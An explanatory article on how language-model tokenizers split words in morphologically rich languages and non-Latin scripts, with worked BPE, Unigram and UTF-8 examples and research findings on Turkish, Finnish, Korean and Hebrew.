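# How tokenization and word structure cause language models to misread non-English text

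## How text becomes tokens, and how languages build words

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, the pieces of text the model works on. Every token must come from a fixed list, the tokenizer's vocabulary. In English a token is often a whole word. In Turkish, Finnish, Korean or Amharic it is more often a fragment, which may not match a meaningful part of the word. Much of the difference arises because developers usually build one vocabulary for all the languages a model serves, from text dominated by English and a few other large languages. The rest comes from the languages themselves, which build and write their words in very different ways.

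### From text to numbers

Each vocabulary entry has a number, and the model receives only a sequence of these numbers, as OpenAI explains in the notes to its tokenizer library. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, run an invented sentence through the tokenizer of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, and get thirteen numbers that begin 11865, 8923, 11 and don't show how the words are spelled. The same tokenizer turns "anyhow" after a space into a single token but splits "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence into "Any" and "how", so the model receives two forms of one word as unrelated numbers.

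The model looks up each number in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later computation. In Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the table has 248,320 rows of 5,120 numbers each, about 1.3 billion numbers in total. Training adjusts a row mostly through the texts in which its token occurs. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this. Computers store text as bytes, and 13 of the 256 possible byte values can never occur in valid text. In all four open models examined, the rows for exactly those 13 values still had the magnitude they had before training. Training does adjust the vector of a rare token, but based on little text.

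### Byte-pair encoding on five Turkish words

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data compression method from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted BPE to represent rare words as sequences of smaller known pieces, because translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and failed on any others.

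Suppose a corpus contains five Turkish word forms: *ev* "house" (5 times), *evler* "houses" (4), *evlerde* "in the houses" (2), *yer* "place" (2) and *güller* "roses" (2). The vocabulary starts as the 29 letters of the Turkish alphabet, and the program writes each word as separate letters. It then counts each pair of adjacent tokens, replaces the most frequent pair with a new token throughout the corpus, and counts again.

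The pair e+v occurs 11 times (five in *ev*, four in *evler* and two in *evlerde*), so *ev* becomes the first new token. The program next merges e+r, which occurs 10 times, into *er*. It then merges l+er, which occurs 8 times, and adds *ler* to the vocabulary.

| Word | Count | Start | After *ev* | After *er* | After *ler* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ev | 5 | e v | ev | ev | ev |
| evler | 4 | e v l e r | ev l e r | ev l er | ev ler |
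| evlerde | 2 | e v l e r d e | ev l e r d e | ev l er d e | ev ler d e |
| yer | 2 | y e r | y e r | y er | y er |
| güller | 2 | g ü l l e r | g ü l l e r | g ü l l er | g ü l ler |

Suppose the developer stops here, with 32 entries, before a fourth merge joins ev and ler, which appear side by side 6 times. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer splits each word into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them, without using frequencies. *Evler* becomes ev+ler, "house" plus the plural ending, which matches the grammatical division. The tokenizer produces this split without any grammar rules because the plural ending is common, so its letters often appear next to each other and get merged.

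The same tokenizer can also split *sever*, "loves", which the corpus did not contain. The word consists of the stem *sev-* and the ending *-er*. The first merge turns s e v e r into s ev e r, the second gives s ev er, and the third does not apply. The cut before er falls on the border between stem and ending, but the cut after s splits the stem and leaves ev, the token for "house", inside an unrelated word. In an English example from Sennrich and colleagues, a toy tokenizer trained on *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider* splits the unseen word *lower* into low+er, exactly on the border. The algorithm is the same, but different letter sequences were frequent in the training words.

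The toy example exaggerates the overlap between the word *ev* and the *ev* inside *sever*. Production tokenizers usually attach the space before a word to the word's first token, so the two would be separate vocabulary entries with separate vectors. They would share an entry only when no space precedes the word *ev*, such as after an opening bracket.

The order of the merges can also cause problems. Signe, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) show this in *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* with the Finnish word *aikaisemmin*, "earlier". A tokenizer they trained only on Finnish has a single token for it. When they appended the Finnish merges to a list of English ones, the English merges e+m and m+in ran first and used letters that the Finnish merges needed. The whole-word token was still in the vocabulary, but the tokenizer could no longer produce it.

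### The Unigram method

Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, proposed a method that works in the opposite direction. A Unigram tokenizer starts with a vocabulary far larger than the developer wants, typically all single characters plus the most frequent letter sequences in the corpus. It estimates a probability for each entry and computes how much worse the vocabulary would fit the corpus without it. It then keeps the entries whose removal would hurt the fit most, for example the top 80 percent, and repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the target size. It never removes single characters, so any word made of them can still be spelled.

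The tokenizer compares all the ways of building a word from the remaining entries. It treats tokens as independent, so the probability of a cut is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, P(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(xₘ), and it picks the cut with the highest product. In the *sever* example, suppose the probabilities are 0.04 for s, 0.05 for ev, 0.05 for er and 0.004 for sev (these numbers are invented). Then s+ev+er has the probability 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0001 and sev+er has 0.004 × 0.05 = 0.0002, so the tokenizer chooses the correct cut, sev+er. It does so whenever the probability of sev is higher than the product of the probabilities of s and ev, here 0.002. But sev has to be common in the training text to remain in the vocabulary after pruning.

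The same calculation shows, as BPE does not, that one text has many possible token sequences. Kudo lists five for "Hello World", including Hell+o+world, with the numbers 13586, 137 and 255, and H+ello+world, with 320, 7363 and 255. The model receives these as different inputs, although a reader would see no difference. The sequence the tokenizer produces is called the canonical tokenization, and ordinary training uses it almost exclusively.

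Neither BPE nor Unigram uses meaning to split text. In Kudo's translation tests, the two scored about the same when each used only its single best segmentation. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that Unigram often follows word structure more closely than BPE, particularly in languages with rich word forms, but that both often place token boundaries according to chance patterns of frequency.

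### The first cut

Before BPE or Unigram runs, a simpler step called pre-tokenization usually splits the text by fixed rules. The rules typically break the text at spaces and punctuation and split long numbers, and later merges cannot cross these breaks. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "it is", which cannot become one token however often it occurs.

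Splitting text at spaces is a reasonable approximation of where words end in English. Chinese, Japanese and Thai put no spaces between words, so long stretches are left uncut and merges may cross word boundaries. In Turkish, one word can express what takes a phrase in English. For example, *evlerimizde* means "in our houses". A tokenizer that cuts at spaces also needs at least one token per word, which limits how few tokens it can use for languages with many short words.

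That limit seems to matter a good deal. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) compares more than 2,700 tokenizers, each trained on one of 97 languages. Some languages compressed better than others even when vocabulary sizes were equal and the content was comparable. Signe and colleagues report that the paper attributes this largely to the cut at spaces. Some newer tokenizers, such as SuperBPE, allow tokens to span several words in a second round of training.

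### One vocabulary for many languages

All languages in a multilingual tokenizer share one vocabulary, and BPE forms each new entry from the pair that is most frequent in the whole training mixture. If English makes up 90 percent of the text and Turkish 1 percent, a pair found only in Turkish has to be 90 times as common within Turkish as an English pair is within English to enter the vocabulary at the same point. Turkish also shares most of its letters with English, so English merges apply to Turkish words even where they don't suit Turkish, just as e+m and m+in applied to the Finnish word.

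Each merge records which pair was the most frequent at that moment, so the merge list reveals the mixture of text the tokenizer learned from. GPT-4o's 52nd merge, for example, joins a semicolon to a line break. That pair must have been the most common after the first 51 merges, which suggests that the text included a lot of program code. Every merge gives an inequality, because its pair must have been at least as frequent as every other pair at that point. Hayase and colleagues solved for the language shares that best satisfy all these inequalities. They estimated that GPT-2's tokenizer, from 2019, learned from text that was 99 percent English, while GPT-4o's learned from text that was 39 percent non-English. Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, reused 100,000 merges from an earlier OpenAI tokenizer and learned its last 27,744 from a mixture estimated to be 48 percent non-English.

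The mixture can change a script's share many times over while the vocabulary stays the same size. The experiments in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) include BPE tokenizers with 128,000 entries, trained on imitations of three different mixtures. The numbers of entries for three East Asian scripts were:

| Mixture imitated | Korean letters | Chinese characters | Japanese kana |
|---|---|---|---|
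| GPT-4o | 2,208 | 2,643 | 325 |
| Mistral NeMo | 4,705 | 1,746 | 970 |
| Chinese-centred | 762 | 40,513 | 205 |

Some scripts have few or no entries in a model's vocabulary. According to *NusaAksara* (2025), a benchmark for Indonesian scripts, Llama 3.1 has 97,272 entries in Latin script, 76 percent of its vocabulary, and 2 in Bengali script. Latin script is also used for French, Vietnamese and Turkish, so the 76 percent is not all English. Shravan (2026), in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, found that Tekken, the tokenizer of Mistral NeMo, has no entries for the script of Odia, a major language of eastern India, so it encodes each Odia character as three separate bytes.

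A large vocabulary does not make up for a language's small share of the entries. Signe and colleagues trained a tokenizer with 24,000 entries on Finnish alone and compared it with Llama 3's tokenizer, which has 128,000. Llama 3's tokenizer needed 1.83 times as many tokens as the Finnish one for the same Finnish sentences. For English, it needed slightly fewer tokens than a 24,000-entry English tokenizer.

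A language's share of the tokenizer's entries also affects the model's internal representations, though less than might be expected. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models that differed only in their languages and tokenizers. Every tokenizer had 64,000 entries, but one spread them over 419 languages and another over only the five in the study. In the English and German model, the internal representations of a sentence and its translation matched reliably from layer 11 with the five-language tokenizer and from layer 13 with the 419-language one. But the better-matched models gained no more from the English text when they learned the other language.

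Adding vocabulary entries for a language does not always help either. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) compared 54 tokenizers over 31 languages in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text made the model predict that language worse in every case. But giving smaller languages a larger share of that text than usual also made predictions in those languages worse, particularly when the model's training text repeated itself. A plausible reason is that the model needs text to learn a vector for each new entry, and a small language has little text.

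### How languages build words

A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that has a meaning or grammatical function. *Cats* has two, *cat* and the plural *-s*. Linguists sort languages by how many morphemes their words tend to contain and how clearly those morphemes can be separated.

An isolating language uses words of about one morpheme each. In Cantonese, "the biggest house" is *zeoi daai gaan uk*, four words meaning "most", "big", a counting word for buildings, and "house". An agglutinative language chains many morphemes together, each usually with one function and a fairly clear border. Turkish *evlerimizde* divides into ev-ler-imiz-de, house-plural-our-in. A morpheme's spelling can still vary. The plural is *-ler* after *ev* and *-lar* after *kitap* "book", because the ending changes to match the vowels before it.

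In a fusional language, one ending marks several grammatical features at once. The *-om* in Russian *stolom*, "with a table", marks both the singular and the instrumental case, and no cut can separate the two. The English *-s* in "reads" likewise marks third person, singular and present tense. Root-and-pattern languages interleave their morphemes. The Arabic root consonants k-t-b carry the idea of writing, and the vowels and additions around them make *kataba* "he wrote", *kitāb* "book" and *maktab* "office". A tokenizer cuts a word into consecutive pieces, and Arabic spelling puts a long vowel between the t and the b of *kitāb*, so no piece can contain the whole root and nothing else.

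These are tendencies, and most languages mix them. A 1960 count by the linguist Joseph Greenberg, which Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, gives about 1.1 morphemes per word for Vietnamese, 1.7 for English and 3.7 for Greenlandic. This matters for tokenizers because it affects how often each word form appears. Course slides by Adam Lopez compare 10,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament in several languages. The English sentences contain 16,000 different words and the Finnish ones 55,000. The average Finnish word is therefore much rarer, so fewer Finnish words get their own entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary and the tokenizer has to assemble more of them from parts.

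### How scripts write them

The script determines what counts as a character, and therefore where a tokenizer can split text without breaking a character. Alphabets such as Latin, Greek and Cyrillic have roughly one letter for each consonant and vowel, so the Turkish word for "house", *ev*, is two characters. In a syllabic script, each character stands for a syllable. The Korean word for "house", 집 (*jip*), is one block built from three letters, and computers normally store the block as one character. Japanese kana write "house" as いえ (*ie*), with one character per syllable, and Cherokee works similarly.

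Most scripts of India are abugidas, in which consonant characters have a built-in vowel and added marks change it. In Hindi घर (*ghar*, "house"), the second character is र (*ra*), and adding a mark makes it रो (*ro*). Computers store the mark as a separate character, so a tokenizer can separate a consonant from its vowel. Linguists often class the Ethiopic script of Amharic as an abugida too, but its vowels are fused into the consonant signs, and computers store each combination as one character. For tokenization, ቤት (*bet*, "house") therefore belongs with Korean and kana. A Chinese character, such as 家 (*jiā*, "home"), generally stands for one syllable and one morpheme, so a tokenizer that cuts between characters rarely breaks a morpheme.

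All of this holds only if the vocabulary has an entry for the character. If it doesn't, the tokenizer uses byte fallback, which spells the character as the bytes that store it in UTF-8, the standard text encoding. A Korean block takes three bytes. How often this happens depends on the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues found that with Qwen3.8's vocabulary, these bytes make up 0.003 percent of the tokens in Russian text and 45 percent in Amharic.

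### Boundary errors and misreadings

A boundary error occurs when a tokenizer splits a morpheme, as in s+ev+er, or fails to split between two morphemes. A misreading is a wrong meaning that the model assigns, whatever the cause. Critics of tokenizers often assume that a boundary error leads to a misreading, but that needs evidence in each case.

Many boundary errors look harmless. If the toy tokenizer made its fourth merge, *evler* would be a single token with no boundary between "house" and the plural. "Houses" is also a single token in most English vocabularies, which causes no obvious trouble because the token has its own vector and appears often enough in training text for the model to learn it. Whole-word tokens may even help. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) cites an experiment in which encoding a string as one token instead of two raised the probability a model gave it by up to 17 times.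 Even splitting *sever* into s+ev+er may do no harm, because the word is common and a model trained on thousands of examples of that sequence can learn what the three tokens mean together. Sennrich and colleagues noted in 2015 that their translation models handled words split too finely fairly well.

Models can also misread text that is tokenized well. Turkish *yüz* means "face", "hundred" or, as a command, "swim", and a model can choose the wrong meaning even when the word is a single token.

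In the research that Meister reviews, a close match between tokens and morphemes does not consistently predict how well a model performs, although one study found that keeping a word's root whole tends to give better internal representations of the word. The risk of misreading should be greatest for a rare or new word, in a language with little training text, in a sentence that gives few clues. The model then relies most on the vectors of the pieces, and a piece that means "house" in other words can pull the result towards houses.

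## How tokenizers split agglutinative words

The Turkish word *anlayabildiklerimizden* means "from the things we were able to understand". Raja (2026) divides it into a verb stem and five suffixes in *வேர்ச்சொல் (VerChol)*, a proposal for tokenizers based on grammar. Most of these morphemes have several forms, depending on the surrounding sounds.

| Morpheme | Function | Other forms of the same morpheme |
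|---|---|---|
| anla | "understand" | anlı, before the present-tense ending *-yor* |
| yabil | "be able to" | yebil, abil, ebil |
| dik | turns the verb into a noun, roughly "what one understood" | dık, duk, dük, tik, tık, tuk, tük, and eight more ending in ğ |
| ler | plural | lar |
| imiz | "our" | ımız, umuz, ümüz, miz, mız, muz, müz |
| den | "from" | dan, ten, tan |

Someone who knows Turkish grammar would split this 22-letter word in five places, but a tokenizer can split it at any of the 21 points between letters. The word is almost certainly too rare to have its own vocabulary entry. Raja does not report how any tokenizer splits it, but other researchers have published how tokenizers split words with some of the same suffixes.

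### Five kinds of boundary error

*Tokens with Meaning* (Bayram, Fincan and colleagues, 2025) tests several tokenizers on a 13-word Turkish sentence that defines what a proverb is. Not counting the full stop, the sentence became 31 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 30 with that of Gemma 3, Google's 2025 open model. Three tokenizers trained on Turkish text produced between 17 and 21. The outputs contain every common kind of boundary error.

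| Error | Word and its morphemes | Output | Tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut inside a stem | kazan-an, "acquiring" | kaz+anan | GPT-4o, Gemma 3 |
| Missed border between stem and suffix | kazan-an | kazanan | all three Turkish ones |
| Missed border between two suffixes, with a cut inside one of them | gün-ümüz-e, "to our day" | gün+ümü+ze | GPT-4o, Gemma 3 |
| Several suffixes in one token | söz-ler-dir, "are sayings" | söz+lerdir | Gemma 3, all three Turkish ones |
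| One suffix under unrelated tokens | geçmiş-ten, "from the past", and bakım-ın-dan, "in terms of" | geçmiş+ten, bakım+ından | GPT-4o, Gemma 3 |

In the last row, the suffix meaning "from" is its own token in one word and the end of a longer token in the other.

The cut in *kazanan* leaves the piece *kaz*, which is also the Turkish word for "goose". GPT-4o's and Gemma 3's tokenizers attach the preceding space to this first piece, so it has the same vocabulary entry as the standalone word *kaz*. Pieces further into a word, like the *ev* in *sever*, rarely share an entry with a whole word. The sentence's first word, *Atasözleri* "proverbs", is built from *ata* "ancestor" and *söz* "word", but GPT-4o's tokenizer splits it into At+as+öz+leri. The first three pieces, read as Turkish words, mean "horse", "hang" and "self", and *At* is also an English preposition.

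Training a tokenizer on Turkish removes some of these errors and adds others. The three Turkish tokenizers keep *kazanan* and *günümüze* whole, so the stems stay intact but token boundaries no longer mark where the suffixes begin. All three still cut *Atasözleri* inside *ata*. Two of them split *mana* "meaning" into man+a, although GPT-4o's tokenizer has a single token for it. The third allows tokens to cross spaces, and one of its tokens joins the suffix *-lı* "with" to the next word, *bir* "a".

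*Morpheus* (Şakar, 2026) tested four standard tokenizers on 50 Turkish words, chosen mostly because a vocabulary was unlikely to contain them. Each tokenizer had a vocabulary of 64,000 entries learned only from Turkish text, so English did not affect the results. WordPiece is closely related to BPE, and byte-level BPE starts its merges from bytes instead of letters.

| Tokenizer | Right number of pieces | Every piece right |
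|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | 32% | 22% |
| Unigram | 28% | 18% |
| BPE | 28% | 16% |
| Byte-level BPE | 48% | 6% |

Byte-level BPE often split words into as many pieces as they have morphemes, but it nearly always cut them in the wrong places. For example, *köpeğim* ("my dog") consists of *köpeğ* and *im*. Both BPE versions split it into *köp* and *eğim*, and the second piece is spelled like the Turkish word for "slope".

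Tokenizers often fuse suffixes in languages other than Turkish too. The Telugu verb *ādhārapaḍatāmu* "we depend" divides into a stem, a tense marker and a person ending, ādhārapaḍa-tā-mu. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives examples in which BPE produces ādhāra+paḍa+tāmu and Unigram produces ādhārapaḍa+tāmu. Both put tense and person into one token. BPE also splits the stem, which counts as an error, but the split falls between the stem's two historical parts, "support" and "fall", so a finer analysis would count it as correct.

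### One suffix under several tokens

Most Turkish suffixes change their vowels to match the vowel before them, a rule called vowel harmony. The plural is therefore *-ler* after *ev* but *-lar* after *kitap*. In *anlayabildiklerimizden*, the last vowel of *yabil* is *i*, so every later suffix contains *e* or *i*. Without *yabil*, the word becomes *anladıklarımızdan*, "from the things we understood". The vowel before the suffixes is now *a*, so all four change, to *dık*, *lar*, *ımız* and *dan*. A Turkish speaker recognises the same four suffixes in both words, but even a tokenizer that splits both words perfectly gives each suffix two unrelated token numbers, one for each form.

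Bayram and colleagues count 177 written forms for the 72 suffixes in their inventory. Having two tokens for the plural probably does little harm, because both forms are very common in training text. A rare suffix appears less often, and its occurrences are split among its forms. Fusing suffixes into one token makes this worse, since a vocabulary that contains *lerdir* needs a separate *lardır* for words with back vowels.

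Stems also change. *Köpek* "dog" becomes *köpeğ-* before a vowel, and *kitap* "book" becomes *kitab-*. Twenty of the 50 words in Şakar's test had a stem altered like this or a loanword stem that breaks the harmony rule. None of the four standard tokenizers split any of the 20 correctly.

Bayram and colleagues give all forms of a suffix the same token ID, so their tokenizer has to work out the right form when it turns tokens back into text. Şakar found that it turns *saatlerde* "at the hours" into *saatlarda*, which is not a word. *Saat* is a loanword that takes -ler despite its a.

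### Why a missed border between suffixes may cost more

Many studies of tokenizers check only whether a cut falls between the stem and the first suffix. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) argue in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* that this overlooks the errors that matter most in agglutinative languages. They compare an invented fusional word with one ending, aaaaa/bc, to an invented agglutinative word with three suffixes, wwwww/xx/yy/zz, where the slashes mark morpheme borders.

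If the tokenizer misses the boundary after the stem, it might produce aaaa/abc and wwwwwx/x/yy/zz. In both words, one token now combines letters from the stem and the ending, and few other words contain that token. The damage is similar in the two languages.

Suppose the tokenizer misses the border between the first two suffixes and produces wwwww/xxy/y/zz. The suffix yy has lost one of its letters to the token before it, and the remaining y may mean nothing to the model. The error can also spread to the next border, as in wwwww/xxy/yzz, where the model has to work out three suffixes from two tokens that match none of them. It can't spread this way in the fusional word, which has only one border. Poelman and colleagues conclude that one lost border in an agglutinative language may do as much harm as many in a fusional one. GPT-4o makes this kind of error when it splits a Turkish word into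 gün+ümü+ze, putting the last letter of *-ümüz* "our" in the same token as the suffix for "to".

They also counted how often tokenizers split words of at least three morphemes at each kind of border. They used Unigram tokenizers, each trained on a single language with a 50,000-entry vocabulary.

| Language | Stem-suffix borders found | Later borders found |
|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 45% |
| Hungarian | 71% | 44% |
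| Finnish | 37% | 20% |
| Turkish | 33% | 28% |

The tokenizers found the later borders less often in 10 of the 13 languages tested. English is one of the 10, but its words seldom have a second suffix. These counts show that the errors are frequent but do not measure how much each one harms a model, so the claim about relative harm still rests on reasoning.

A result from Turkish suggests that the harm depends on how tokenization obscures the border between morphemes. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. For example, *Ahmet hiçbir şey yapmadı* ("Ahmet didn't do anything") is correct, but *Ahmet hiçbir şey yaptı*, without the negative suffix *-ma*, is ungrammatical because *hiçbir* needs a negation. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent.

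Goldfish, a family of small language models with a separate model for each language, scored 62.7 percent on the Turkish pairs after training on 100 megabytes of text, its lowest score in any of the 33 languages. Turkish has two suffixes spelled *-ma*, and Güven and colleagues suspect that they caused the low score. One marks negation, as in *duymadı* "did not hear", and the other turns a verb into a noun, as in *duymayı* "hearing". The Goldfish tokenizer starts both words with the same token, *duyma*. Another small model, ParalleLM, splits them into *duy+madı* and *duy+mayı* and scored 75.5 percent with less training text.

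Both tokenizers miss a morpheme boundary. ParalleLM's tokenizer fuses two suffixes, but the resulting token madı can always mean "did not", while Goldfish's duyma could be either word until the next token arrives. Fusing whole suffixes, as in wwwww/xxyy/zz, may therefore be fairly harmless compared with splitting a suffix or attaching an ambiguous one to the stem. The two models differ in more than their tokenizers, though, so the comparison is only suggestive. The Goldfish model trained on a gigabyte of text scored 93.2 percent, so more data also removed most of the problem.

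### Can models handle suffix combinations they have not seen?

A model can do well on common words by memorizing them, but speakers of languages such as Turkish and Finnish must also build and understand words they have never met. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues, 2024) introduces two tasks to measure this ability in models.

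In one task, the model gets a stem and a shuffled list of suffixes and has to build the correct word. In another, it also gets a finished word and has to judge whether that word is grammatical. The wrong words use the same suffixes in a wrong order and are selected for their resemblance to the correct word. A stricter score, called coherence, counts a set of suffixes as solved only if the model correctly judges every word built from it.

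Each task had a second version with invented stems, and the model was told what each stem meant, so it only had to apply the grammar. The Turkish test had 1,049 words with one to seven suffixes, and the Finnish words had up to six. Two native speakers of each language did a sample of the tasks, 70 items in Turkish and 60 in Finnish. The models were GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Qwen 2.5 and, for Turkish only, Aya 23.

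GPT-4 did best on both tasks. The other models hardly beat random ordering when they had to build words. The table shows how many points GPT-4 scored below the native speakers.

| Task | Turkish, real stems | Turkish, invented stems | Finnish, real stems | Finnish, invented stems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the word | 43 | 51 | 40.8 | 48.9 |
| Judging all versions correctly | 19.1 | 46.5 | 8.8 | 25.2 |

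Invented stems and longer words made almost no difference to native speakers, but GPT-4's success at building Turkish words fell to nearly zero as the number of suffixes approached seven. Scores rose by up to 20 points when the suffixes were given in the right order, so much of the difficulty lay in ordering them, as a speaker does to produce a word like *anlayabildiklerimizden*.

In a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers, 79 percent were ungrammatical when the stem was invented, compared with 31 percent when it was real. Its wrong answers with real stems were usually existing Turkish words that did not follow the instructions, often with suffixes nobody had asked for. It seems to have used familiar words where it could.

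Ismayilzada and colleagues then tested whether the tokenizer caused the failures. They repeated the word-building task with pieces cut by GPT-4's own tokenizer in place of the morphemes, and the scores barely changed. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the model failed because the morphemes in the prompt did not match its tokens. Both versions used the same model, so the test cannot show how well GPT-4 would have done if it had learned Turkish from text that was split better.

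GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models' results look much better, though on easier tasks. On Güven and colleagues' sentence pairs, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 97.8 percent in Turkish and 95.0 percent in Finnish, against 99.1 percent in English. There is no full human score for comparison, but a Turkish speaker who checked 30 of the pairs objected to none. Başar and Bisazza (2026), in *A Morphology-Aware Evaluation of Turkish Syntax in Large Language Models*, report that models tend to score higher on Turkish grammar when their tokens match morphemes more closely, but warn that an uneven mix of morphemes in a benchmark may also affect the results.

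Choosing the better of two sentences is far easier than building a seven-suffix word. Güven and colleagues also took their sentences from existing Turkish texts and included no invented stems. High scores on these sentences show that current models have learned the grammar of ordinary Turkish words, but not whether they still fail on long new ones.

### Turkish and Hebrew verbs

*Modelling the Morphology of Verbal Paradigms* (Samo and Merlo, 2026) compares a model whose tokenizer splits Turkish verbs into many small pieces with one whose tokenizer keeps them nearly whole. The first model did no worse, which suggests that bad splits alone don't make suffixes unreadable.

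The test used four verb forms in Turkish and Hebrew. For *yaz-* "write", Turkish adds *-ıl* for the passive ("be written"), *-dır* for the causative ("make someone write") and both for the causative passive. Hebrew, like Arabic, builds words from roots and patterns, and it expresses the same four meanings by changing the pattern. Ordinary Hebrew spelling leaves out most of the vowels. Each test item showed three complete pairs of sentences that illustrate verb forms, then half of a fourth pair, and the task was to choose which of four sentences completes it.

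Samo and Merlo turned each sentence into a vector by averaging a language model's vectors for its tokens. They then trained a small separate network, not the language model itself, to answer the puzzles from these vectors, using 7,200 puzzles for training and 800 others for testing. A good score means that the sentence vectors contain the information about the verb form.

For each language, one study compared a model trained only on that language with Electra, a Google model that served as the multilingual one. The Turkish model split verbs into 1.9 tokens on average and tended to leave the passive or causative suffix attached to the stem. Electra split active Turkish verbs into 3.8 tokens and causative passive ones into 6.9, with about two letters per token.

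In Turkish, the single-language model and Electra identified verb forms about equally well. The active form was the hardest to identify, and the causative passive, which has two suffixes, was the easiest. In Hebrew, the single-language model reached an average F1 score of 0.835, where 1 is perfect, while Electra reached only 0.333, close to chance. Electra's vocabulary consists mostly of pieces in Latin script, so its tokenizer cut Hebrew verbs into single letters.

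Samo and Merlo attribute the difference to how the two languages mark verbs. A Turkish suffix is a continuous string of letters that looks much the same in every verb, so the model can recognize it whether it is part of a large token or split into several small ones. The Hebrew patterns are spread through the word and sometimes differ by one letter in the middle. When the researchers reduced each sentence to its verb, Electra improved a great deal in Hebrew but still confused the causative with its passive, which shares several letters with it.

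The result does not contradict Ismayilzada and colleagues, because the tasks differ. Samo and Merlo's models only had to tell apart verbs from existing texts, each with one or two suffixes of interest. The study also had no human scores for comparison, and its models were small and represent sentences rather than write text. Within those limits, the study is good evidence that a boundary error in a regular Turkish verb does not necessarily prevent the model from detecting the suffix.

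## How syllabic scripts are encoded and split

A Turkish suffix is a sequence of letters, so a cut in the right place always separates it from its stem, though a tokenizer may not cut there. Korean is also agglutinative, but some of its endings are a single letter inside a syllable block, which computers normally store as one character. A tokenizer that cuts between characters cannot separate such an ending, and one that cuts between bytes splits the block at points that don't match the boundaries between its letters.

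### From one character to three bytes

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, gives the Korean block 강 (*gang*) the number 44,053. In binary this is 1010110000010101, which has sixteen digits, but a byte holds only eight. UTF-8 divides the digits into groups of four, six and six and puts a marker before each group. The marker 1110 indicates the start of a three-byte character, and 10 indicates that the character continues.

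| | First byte | Second byte | Third byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 1110 | 10 | 10 |
| Digits of the number | 1010 | 110000 | 010101 |
| The whole byte, in hexadecimal | EA | B0 | 95 |

In the last row, each byte is written in the usual shorthand, as two symbols from 0–9 and A–F. Eight of the 24 binary digits are markers that let a program find the start of a character anywhere in a file but don't help identify the character.

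The length of a character in UTF-8 depends only on its Unicode number. *Beyond Perplexity* (Moon, Oba and colleagues, 2026) gives the ranges as one byte for numbers up to 127, two up to 2,047, three up to 65,535 and four beyond that. English letters take one byte each, while characters in the syllabic scripts all take three.

| Script | Character | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| English | e | 65 |
| Turkish | ü | C3 BC |
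| Korean | 강 (*gang*) | EA B0 95 |
| Japanese kana | か (*ka*) | E3 81 8B |
| Ethiopic | ት (*t*) | E1 89 B5 |
| Cherokee | Ꭸ (*ge*) | E1 8E A8 |
| Inuktitut | ᐃ (*i*) | E1 90 83 |

A Korean syllable block takes three bytes, while "gang" in English letters takes four. However, an English tokenizer has almost certainly merged common groups of four letters into single tokens, and it merges the bytes of a Korean block into one token only if that block appeared often enough in its training data.

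### From bytes to tokens

Most recent tokenizers use byte-level BPE, which starts with the block 강 as three bytes, EA, B0 and 95. The first two bytes also begin 63 neighbouring blocks, so the pair EA B0 is more common than any single block and tends to become a token early. A later merge may add 95 and complete the block. If the vocabulary includes both merges, 강 is a single token or part of a longer one. If it includes only the first, 강 is two tokens, EA B0 and 95, and if it includes neither, 강 is three.

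Some older tokenizers use single bytes only as a fallback. The one for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, builds its vocabulary from characters, so a syllable block without an entry always becomes three byte tokens. In *Bit-level BPE*, Moon, Hiraoka and Okazaki (2025) ran this tokenizer on three sets of translated texts. Single bytes made up 52 percent of the tokens in the Japanese–Korean set, 48.8 percent in the English–Chinese set and 23.4 percent in the English–Japanese set. Japanese probably needs fewer byte tokens because even a small vocabulary has room for the kana.

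Larger vocabularies have made byte fallback rare in ordinary Korean, but they don't cover every block. Shravan counted 6,401 Korean tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary, so at least 4,771 of the 11,172 possible blocks have no token of their own. Most of these blocks rarely occur. *The Right Byte First* (Kim, 2026) found that in running text, the tokenizer of Qwen3, an Alibaba model from 2025, splits 4.74 percent of Korean characters and 0.61 percent of Chinese characters across tokens.

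The mix of languages in a tokenizer's training text also affects how often it splits characters. In *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, tokenizers with only 32,000 entries split between 0.2 and 0.6 percent of Korean, Chinese and kana characters into three or more pieces. When a cap of 50 megabytes per language cut the three languages' share of the training text from 26.5 to 3 percent, the rate rose to between 3.5 and 5.5 percent.

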